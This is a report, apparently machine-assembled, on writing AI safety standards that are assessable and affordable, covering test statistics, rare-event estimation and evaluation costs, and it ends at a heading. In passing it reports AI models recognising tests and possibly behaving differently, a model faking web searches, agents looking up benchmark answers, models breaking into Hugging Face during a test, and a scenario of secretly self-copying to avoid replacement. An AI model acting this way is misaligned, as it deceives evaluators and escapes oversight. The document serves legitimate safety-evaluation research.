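# Making AI safety standards assessable and affordable: which risks to test and which to monitor

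## What makes a safety standard assessable and affordable?

An AI safety standard is a requirement on an AI model or on the company that develops it. It may appear in a law, a code of practice, a standards body's document, or the company's own policy. In older industries, products such as car brakes, surgical instruments and HIV tests have to meet written requirements before anyone may sell them. The requirements for AI are newer and mostly vaguer. A vague requirement gives little protection because no one can tell whether a developer has met it, and a requirement that takes a year and a lot of money to check is not much better.

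Legislators tend to set the aims and leave the detail to others. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes how this works in Europe. The Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk AI system, but does not define the word. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for turning such phrases into steps a company can follow, together with their international counterparts, ISO and IEC. The resulting standards are voluntary, but a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act. A standard usually takes about three years to write and often more than five to update. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most AI risk management standards predate "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and were written with narrow, single-purpose systems in mind.

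A safety standard typically has two parts, a condition that triggers it and an obligation that follows. For example, a standard might require that if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, its developer must not release it until outside experts have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The trigger here is a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of a harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, restricting who may use it, or running a classifier (a second program that reads the conversation and blocks dangerous content). Several companies have adopted policies with this structure, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early ones also set conditions for halting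 development when safeguards fall short.

A trigger can also be based on a proxy for capability. The usual proxy is the amount of computing power used in training, which tends to rise with capability. Developers have to count it anyway, so it is very cheap to check. But it is also crude, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, concedes that it could miss dangerous systems.

A standard is *assessable* if a competent outsider with the right access can decide whether the developer has met it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports a common complaint that company policies are too vague for outsiders to verify. It cites a British government recommendation that makes a good working test: a company should define its thresholds so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed them. A standard is *affordable*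 if checking it requires no more money, time, staff and intrusion than the risk and the developer's means justify. A standard that is affordable for a company with billions in revenue may therefore be unaffordable for a small one.

### Results, performance and process

A requirement can address the result ("the model must not do X"), measured performance ("at most N failures in this test") or the developer's process ("the developer must assess X and publish what it finds"). The choice strongly affects how easily anyone can check the requirement, how much the check costs, and how closely the requirement relates to the harm that matters.

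Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, give an everyday example to test this on. A restaurant uses a general-purpose model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. Later it lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergens, and a wrong answer can kill a customer.

Suppose a regulator writes a result requirement: the assistant must never tell an allergic customer that an unsafe dish is safe. The requirement is easy to write and states the desired outcome directly, but no inspector can confirm in advance that the assistant will meet it. Breaches come to light one at a time, after a customer has fallen ill, connected the illness to the conversation and complained. An inspector can then prove a breach, but can never prove that the restaurant complied. Enforcement is also expensive because each case needs its own investigation.

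A performance requirement might allow at most two wrong answers to a fixed set of 1,000 allergy questions. Two inspectors can then run the same questions and compare counts, provided the requirement also fixes the model's settings and the number of runs, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Someone has to write the questions, establish the right answers, and run the test again whenever the model or the menu changes. The test also measures the harm only indirectly, because diners mumble, misspell and ask whether the satay is "okay for my son", and the 1,000 questions may not include anything like that.

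Regulators in other fields have made performance requirements work very well. Pouget and Zuhdi cite a European Commission specification for diagnostic tests for conditions such as HIV, which sets out how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, what to record and which scores count as a pass. But Coglianese and Crum point out that the regulator has to know about the problem beforehand and have some way to test or monitor for it. For example, a performance standard for taking restaurant orders would have left out questions about allergies if the regulator had not known that allergies were a problem.

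Under a process requirement, the restaurant or its supplier would have to assess the risk of wrong allergy answers, act on what it found and publish the assessment. Checking that the assessment exists takes minutes, but judging its quality takes longer and requires an expert. A company can also carry out every step and still run a dangerous assistant. However, a duty to look for new risks covers uses that the regulator never imagined, which neither a ban on known results nor a fixed test can do. This is the main reason Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour process requirements for AI, which they call management-based regulation. They cite evidence from other fields: toxic air pollution fell in US states that required firms to plan for its prevention, and foodborne illness fell after regulators required food producers to plan for hazards.

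That evidence is encouraging, but it relied on counts of pollution and illnesses. Many harms from AI have no such count, so a regulator could impose a process and never learn whether it helped. Process requirements can also be inflexible. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects that the EU's AI Act locks in detailed procedures that may suit credit scoring in a bank but make no sense for moderating posts on a social platform. It adds that the Act can entirely miss harms that arise from the way a model and a platform interact.

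Standard-setters must also decide how precisely to word each requirement. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as that frontier AI should be safe and secure, with a rule that names the exact protocol for evaluating a model. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer but cost more to enforce, because the regulator needs people who can judge each case. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as knowledge improves. This recommendation explicitly assumes that regulators are currently better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If that assumption is wrong, there is a stronger case for adding more rules sooner.

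### The rule that a requirement must be verifiable

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which sets the rules for drafting ISO and IEC standards, allows only requirements that can be objectively verified. It rules out phrases like "sufficiently strong", since two inspectors can disagree about what is sufficient. Drafters also may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime if no known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee is not a substitute for such a test. This wording comes from the 2021 edition, which appears to be current, since slides from JISC/JSA (2026), Japan's standards organisations, show the new Part 1 of the Directives still citing it.

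ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide for drafters of standards, codes and regulations, confirms that Part 2's provisions on conformity assessment are mandatory for ISO and IEC committees. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process or organisation fulfils specified requirements, whether by testing, inspection, audit or later surveillance. The guide also separates three things that a drafter might confuse: the requirement, the method for checking it, and the rules for whoever issues the certificate.

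AI researchers often treat a safety requirement and the test for it as the same thing. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standardised test sets) for the security and safety of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Most of the benchmarks never state the requirements they test. A developer can report a score on one of these, and a reader can compare it with others, but neither can say what the model has to do to count as safe, so in practice the benchmark becomes the definition of safety.

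Under the ISO/IEC rule, an AI standard cannot include the requirement "The model will never help anyone build a weapon", because no test of reasonable length can confirm a "never". *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) makes a related criticism of current laws and codes. Governments have begun to ask for assurance about what a model's internal workings represent and how it will behave as an agent over a long stretch of work, but tests that look only at its outputs cannot establish either.

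Deleting the sentence does nothing about the danger, so the drafter can instead replace it with a verifiable requirement about the developer's conduct. Much AI standardisation has taken this approach. Pouget and Zuhdi argue that AI standards are vague on technical matters and emphasise governance, transparency and human control because machine learning systems are difficult to verify. An engineer can break conventional software into components and check each against its specification, but a trained neural network can't be divided this way, so assessors have to test it from outside. A process requirement satisfies the rule, but an assessor who checks it verifies something about the company and may learn very little about the model.

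### Before release and after it

Another option is to check a system once it is in use, since people can sometimes verify then what they could not verify beforehand. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes a standard for self-driving cars from IEEE, an engineers' association. The standard lists 23 attributes that an assessor can verify by inspection and, separately, six that only real-world validation can demonstrate.

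A *test*, or evaluation, is a planned measurement of what a model can do or tends to do. In this report, tests take place before release unless stated otherwise. *Monitoring* means watching a model in real use for signs of harm, through automated classifiers, human review, user reports and incident reports. In the restaurant example, the 1,000 questions are a test, while keeping a log of allergy conversations and having a member of staff read a sample each week is monitoring.

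Some risk remains whatever the developer does. In established product safety, manufacturers rate each hazard by likelihood and severity, plot it on a grid, and reduce the risk from any hazard in the unacceptable region. The risk that remains once safeguards are in place is the *residual risk*. Pouget and Zuhdi note that manufacturers must then show that the product's benefits outweigh this risk, and must monitor the product after sale in case they underestimated it.

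Yoo argues that a standard should state how much risk is acceptable and compare it with the real alternative. For a self-driving car, that is a competent human driver, not a world without accidents. Even a model that is right 99.999 per cent of the time errs once in 100,000 answers, so a service that gives ten million answers a day will make about a hundred errors daily. If the errors are misheard drink orders, nobody should spend much to prevent them, but wrong answers about peanuts could harm people with allergies. An assessor cannot tell from the percentage alone which kind of error the service makes.

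### Cheap checks that miss the harm

A requirement can be verifiable and inexpensive and still fail to achieve its purpose. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI tools. An inspector could check compliance by reading the list of inputs. But a model can learn to discriminate from variables that correlate with race, such as zip codes, so a tool that passes inspection may still treat people unfairly. They warn that the ban can even do harm if it prevents developers from finding and correcting the bias.

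A requirement that measured the harm more directly would compare how the tool treats different groups. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that, for systems that evaluate people for jobs, a consistent gap of 20 per cent between the scores of protected groups could prompt further investigation. The figure would be much lower for systems that decide access to medical care. Such a requirement is still assessable, but it costs more, because the assessor needs scores broken down by group and somebody with the authority to decide must set how large a gap is too large. Pouget and Zuhdi found the standards bodies reluctant to set such figures for fundamental rights because the bodies felt they lacked the expertise and authority.

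So a drafter who looks only at ease and price will tend to count inputs, documents and computing power. The opposite mistake is to demand a direct test of every harm, which no one can carry out. Even a modest plan to test one model on 1,000 topics, in 20 languages, with 100 tools and 50 ways of phrasing each request requires 100 million conversations. Someone must then judge the answers, and repeat the whole process for the next version of the model. Real use varies even more. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) asks how a regulator could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when it was certified. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that good performance on a finite set of tests cannot guarantee a neural network's behaviour across the unlimited range of conditions it will meet in use.

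Coglianese and Crum mention a Massachusetts Institute of Technology repository of more than 1,000 AI risks. No developer will build a good test for each, and few regulators could afford to check the results. So someone has to decide, for each risk, whether to test for it now, monitor for it later, do both, or do neither and say so. A decision to do neither needs a written reason, because outsiders have nothing to examine or dispute when a developer leaves a risk off the list without saying so.

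## How rare a harm can testing rule out?

Suppose the restaurant's assistant answers all 1,000 allergy questions correctly. It could still make mistakes, because an assistant that gets one answer in 2,000 wrong would have about a 60 per cent chance of a perfect score. The restaurant can conclude only that the error rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of questions.

### The zero-failure bound

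Call the chance of failure in a single trial p, and assume for now that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p so high that a clean run of this length would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate:

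p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.) For the restaurant's 1,000 questions, the limit is 0.3 per cent. A chain of restaurants that receives 100,000 allergy questions a year could therefore still give 300 wrong answers after a perfect score on the test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at 1 cent a trial | Cost at $10 a trial | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
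|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $30,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $3 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 | $30 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million | $30 billion | 1 |

The two prices are illustrative. One cent might buy a short question with automatic marking, and $10 a long task for an agent. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes 3 million trials. At one cent each, these cost $30,000, which a large developer can easily afford. At $10 each, they cost $30 million, which it would pay only if the answer mattered a great deal. These figures assume that no trial fails. A single failure raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

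Researchers do now run tests of this size. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) put up to a million variants of school maths problems to several models. Where a model made no mistakes, it reports an upper limit of 5.3 in a million. (The 3/n rule would give 3 in a million; the higher figure corresponds to accepting a 0.5 per cent chance of error instead of 5.)

A failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial, so a standard that gives a rate without its unit is not assessable. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes failures per response, per conversation and per hour, and separates all of these from expected severity. If a conversation has 50 responses, a rate of one in a million per response becomes about one in 20,000 per conversation.

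### The same limit in cars and aircraft

Self-driving cars raise the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far they would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. Americans then suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula above, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years, and longer if anyone died. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Safer cars would need even longer, because deaths would be rarer. Common harms take much less driving to test for. A few million miles without an injury or crash would be enough to show that the rates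 of both were acceptable.

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000. They also examined a popular shortcut: fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extrapolating. For one program in their data, the extrapolated rate reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

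Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In their analysis, a person who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for some period should give it a 50:50 chance of surviving another period of the same length. A tester who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore has to watch for a billion hours or start with strong grounds for confidence. The same reasoning limits how much confidence a good track record can add. If a developer's method has produced n safe products out of n, the next has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being safe, so after ten successes the eleventh product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short.

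They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failure. AI developers update their models often. Strictly, each update resets the count of clean trials to zero, unless the developer has some other reason to think the change did not affect the relevant behaviour.

Language models can be tested faster than cars and flight computers, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and a test conversation doesn't have to take as long as a real one. Butler and Finelli accepted that very fast testing of a slow system could in principle establish extremely low failure rates. But they added that somebody must also decide whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

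### When the trials don't represent real use

The bound applies only to the kind of trial that the tester ran, and a model's behaviour changes a lot with the wording of a request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful questions, had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each, and estimated how often several open-weight models would give a harmful answer. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst paraphrase. A tester could run the original wording a million times without discovering the higher rate.

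Another gap in testing agents is that many safety tests describe a situation in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers are unlikely to represent what an agent would do in that situation, though they concede that their evidence is preliminary. Their example is a question that asks whether the model would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. An agent in that position would actually receive lunch plans, a cheerful email about the new model, a fire safety policy and a list of files, and nobody would point out the opportunity to copy itself or offer it two options.

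Correlated trials cause a less visible problem. If a tester reaches 3 million trials by running 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each, and whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the prompt, the tester has effectively run only 1,000 trials. The limit is then 3 in 1,000, not one in a million. Correlation also makes it unsafe to multiply the miss rates of separate safeguards. If a model and a separate classifier each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, the pair misses one in a million only if their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software versions written by separate teams don't fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by the other more likely.

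The calculated limit is also correct only if the grader, usually another model, detects every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the true limit is twice as high.

The assumption of random trials fails for attackers, because they look for prompts that work and then share them. Even an unskilled attacker can keep asking the same question. Angell and colleagues asked five models 313 harmful questions without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the questions when it gave only its most likely answer, and to 74 per cent at least once when each question was asked 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

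### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The clues were mostly mundane, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py.

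A model may be able to spot a test when asked, but it is less likely to think about being tested unprompted. In tests of alignment (whether a model pursues goals its developer would accept), GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples, depending on the test, compared with 0.018 per cent in real traffic. Such reasoning may not change what the model does, but where it does, more trials do not help. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, 3 million clean trials give no information about its behaviour with customers.

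Williams and colleagues propose taking conversations that users had with the previous model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, graders count the known kinds, and the developer records the rates as predictions to check after release. On all three of their measures of whether a model recognises a test, the results for these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic.

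The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, largely because the simulated environment differed too much from the real one.

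Realistic prompts also do nothing to change the arithmetic. The threshold that the study set for detecting a new misbehaviour was about 0.003 per cent, which is what the 3/n rule gives for 100,000 clean conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. (The chance that it would is about 10 per cent.)

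### Estimating rates too low to observe

Researchers have developed two main ways of estimating failure rates that would take too many tests to measure directly. One is to extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a prompt that doesn't produce a harmful answer on the first attempt might produce one on the thousandth. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of producing the harm, and most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. They measure these probabilities on a small sample of prompts, take the ten highest, and fit a line to predict how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

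Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harm (10 to the power −6), and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10 to the power −4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. Testers can therefore estimate the risk of failure at larger scales from a sample that contained no actual failure.

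Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler statistical model did so in 72 per cent. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that deployment prompts would come from the same source as the sample. The experiments included no attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The method is therefore a reasonable early warning for ordinary use but weak evidence about determined misuse.

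The other way is to make failures common on purpose and then correct the estimate to account for this, which statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose a tester alters a model so that it gives a harmful answer in half of its runs, and calculates that the original model is 100,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers. The estimated rate for the original model is then half of one in 100,000, or five in a million, and the tester needs only a handful of runs to reach it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the general problem and compares approaches on small models. Searching for inputs that trigger the rare output and reweighting them worked better than fitting a curve to the model's internal scores, and both beat plain sampling.

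*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark, in which the rare event is a small model choosing one particular word fragment. The true rates, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, are known only because Wu and Hilton ran more than 4 billion random inputs. For the rarest events, the search-based method often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. This is a serious weakness, because an assessor could easily mistake that zero for proof of safety. The curve-fitting method overestimated the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its estimates varied more. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would be worse.

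Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers from larger models. They push a model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, sample from this unsafe version, and reweight the samples to estimate how often the original model would answer harmfully. They matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method needs access to the model's weights, which few outside assessors have. They checked it against only 10,000 plain samples per question, so nobody has confirmed its much smaller estimates, some as low as five in a trillion. For one question, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, but a paraphrase had a 14 per cent chance of a harmful answer.

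Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviours just by sending prompts and reading replies. They send a batch of prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate variations whose results are at least as severe, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth each time, six rounds reach a probability of one in a million. With as few as 200 replies, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But they generate the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs a behaviour whose severity can be measured by degrees, such as answer length, so it doesn't work for a harm that gives no sign until it happens.

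These methods can make one test as informative as ten ordinary ones, and sometimes many more. They all still require knowing what users will ask. Researchers have been able to check the methods only on harms common enough to measure by brute-force testing, so a regulator should treat a figure of one in a billion from any of them as a rough estimate.

### Rare failures and rare catastrophes

For some harms, it is better to test whether the harm is possible at all, using a capability test, than to measure the failure rate. If a model might help someone release a dangerous pathogen, no regulator can wait to count the cases, and even one in a billion uses would be too many. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as what it tends to do. For example, a model may know how to make a weapon but reliably refuse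 to explain it. Testing the refusals requires a huge number of trials, while testing the knowledge may take a few hundred, because a model that has an ability will usually show it when the conditions are right.

One clear success proves that the danger exists, however rarely it would occur in practice, but a string of failures is weaker evidence. The 3/n rule still applies, so 300 failures rule out only a success rate above 1 per cent, and a patient attacker can try more than 100 times. Testers therefore try to make the task easier than in reality, for example by switching off refusals and supplying tools and expert help. If the model still fails, it ought to be even less likely to succeed in ordinary use.

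That inference is reasonable but not certain. Mechanical engineers make a similar inference when they test a bridge by overloading it, but Littlewood and Strigini caution that software has no clear equivalent of load, because it fails on odd combinations of events rather than from too much of one thing. A model that recognises the test might also perform below its ability, and a tester who doesn't know the best way to prompt it will underestimate what it can do.

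Capability tests can also rule out a harm only while models fail them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect models' propensities to matter more as models become capable of more dangerous actions. Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to show that the model won't use it and that the safeguards will work, which requires evidence that failure rates are very low under deliberate attack.

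## What does testing cost, and how much is enough?

A developer has to pay for a great many trials to show that its safeguards hold up under attack. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the fullest public records of prices. The researchers ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at a single task, cost about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. Putting one agent through a benchmark cost an average of $13 for the cheapest benchmark and over $450 for Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing. The researchers left one expensive model out of Online Mind2Web because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

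The price also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. On the Online Mind2Web benchmark, a pairing of model and scaffold that cost $171 was two percentage points more accurate than one that cost $1,577.

Testing agents on harder tasks costs more. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the cost of evaluating one agent at about $9,500. Around $8,000 of that pays for the agent's model and $1,320 for another model to grade the work.

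These prices cover one attempt at each task, which is often too few. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Running every task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and PaperBench's to more than $75,000 per agent, excluding auditors' fees. Most university groups cannot afford $320,000, though it is only about 0.6 per cent of what a company spends on a model that takes $50 million to train.

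### Why cheaper models have not made testing cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, even as the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. It combined past prices with records of how much text models processed on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The software data were too thin to rule out no change at all in the price of reaching a given score. The cost of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

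Both trends are possible because the bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, which are the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the new best model uses 100 times as many, the bill rises tenfold. Newer models are often larger, and they write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer.

The newest models matter most for safety testing, and falling AI prices do little to make them cheaper to test. Cottier estimates in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year. Falling prices do make a dangerous ability available to more people once it exists. If a regulator waits until testing for that ability becomes affordable, many people will already be able to afford the ability by the time the regulator gets the result.

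### Small budgets can hide dangerous abilities

Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task. Until recently this did little harm, because most agents got stuck early and would have wasted extra tokens. That has changed for cyber tasks, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the security company Irregular. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks went unsolved with a limit of 10 million tokens but were solved with a limit of 50 million.

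At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because it involves many tasks, each run several times. Success also rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so testers have to double their spending each time they want to add about the same number of percentage points.

A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured the effect by the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the most advanced models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about two hours to about 14. If a company had set a capability threshold at eight hours, the same model would fall well below it at the lower limit and well above it at the higher one. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours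 until it had at least 30 million tokens.

Settings other than the token limit can have a similar effect. In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce known security flaws, GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7 per cent of tasks with minimal reasoning and 22 per cent with high reasoning.

Larger token budgets don't improve performance on every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But a standard for cyber risk that omits the token budget is not assessable, because two honest assessors could put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold.

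Irregular proposes setting the budget by the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten runs at $2 each produce one success, ten at $10 produce eight, and ten at $50 produce nine. The cost per success is $20, then $12.50, then about $56, so $10 a run gives the best value. That is a good guide to what an attack would cost a cost-conscious criminal, but a government might be willing to pay for the ninth success. AISI is working on a stricter criterion, which it calls the minimum informative budget, where the tester checks whether more computing power still lets the model solve harder tasks.

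### Time and access

Testing takes time as well as money for tokens. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, and running one could take weeks if the tasks ran one after another. Their shared software cut set-up to hours by giving every benchmark a common interface, and running time to hours by spreading the tasks over hundreds of machines.

Outside testers often can't use this solution. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. Several testers may also have to share one connection with a usage cap. More money would not help, because the developer controls the deadline and the cap and gives access voluntarily. A former researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with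 the companies.

Writing new tests is also getting more expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive said one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers sell them. Ten would cost more than running the whole agent leaderboard eight times. Testers also need secure places to run tests of dangerous abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during a safety test.

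### Ways to cut the bill

Many test questions add little information, so testers can save money by dropping them. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers used 100 to 200 times less computing to run HELM, a large collection of question-and-answer tests, and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another group cut a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions, with an error of about 2 per cent.

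The savings are much smaller for agents, at a factor of about 2 to 3.5. Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to begin with, and each task takes a long run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier attempts solved, because the information a result gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of solving the task. This is 0.25 for an even chance and less than 0.05 for a 5 per cent chance. Across seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents. Predictions of their scores were much less reliable, especially for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold.

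That is a serious loss for safety testing, because the rule excludes the tasks that nearly every earlier agent failed, where a new dangerous ability would first appear. A regulator also needs to know whether a model can carry out an attack, which can't be determined from its rank among other models. Ndzomga accepts that the method is unsuitable for claims about absolute ability, and warns that a sudden jump in capability can make the selected tasks obsolete. Ndzomga also argues that absolute scores are misleading even on full benchmarks, because the tasks are not a representative sample and graders often make mistakes. These flaws are a good reason to build better benchmarks, but a capability threshold still needs an absolute measure.

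A random sample is a safer way to save money because the tester knows in advance how much precision will be lost. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks and comes with a random subset of 300, which costs about a fifth as much to run. If a model solves 20 per cent of tasks, the margin of error grows from about 2 percentage points on the full set to about 4.5 on the subset. If it solves none, the upper limit on its success rate rises from 0.2 to 1 per cent.

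Testers can also save money by leaving out part of the task. One version of PaperBench cuts the cost to about $4,200 by not running the code the agent writes, so testers don't find out whether the code works.

Finally, testers can avoid paying for the same results twice. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* says that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often repeat one another's tests because most publish only a score. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shrinking tests put together. It gives no calculation, but Ndzomga's study was possible only because two leaderboards had published results for every agent on every task. Detailed logs also help testers find bad tests. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one scaffold's results after an automated reading of the logs showed that the scaffold's instructions contained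 examples from the benchmark.

Old logs can't show what a new model will do, and publishing everything about a test makes cheating easier. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the answers online. For tests of dangerous abilities, it therefore seems best to publish the scores, settings and budgets but keep the tasks private, as AISI does with its cyber tasks.

### A legal test of proportionality

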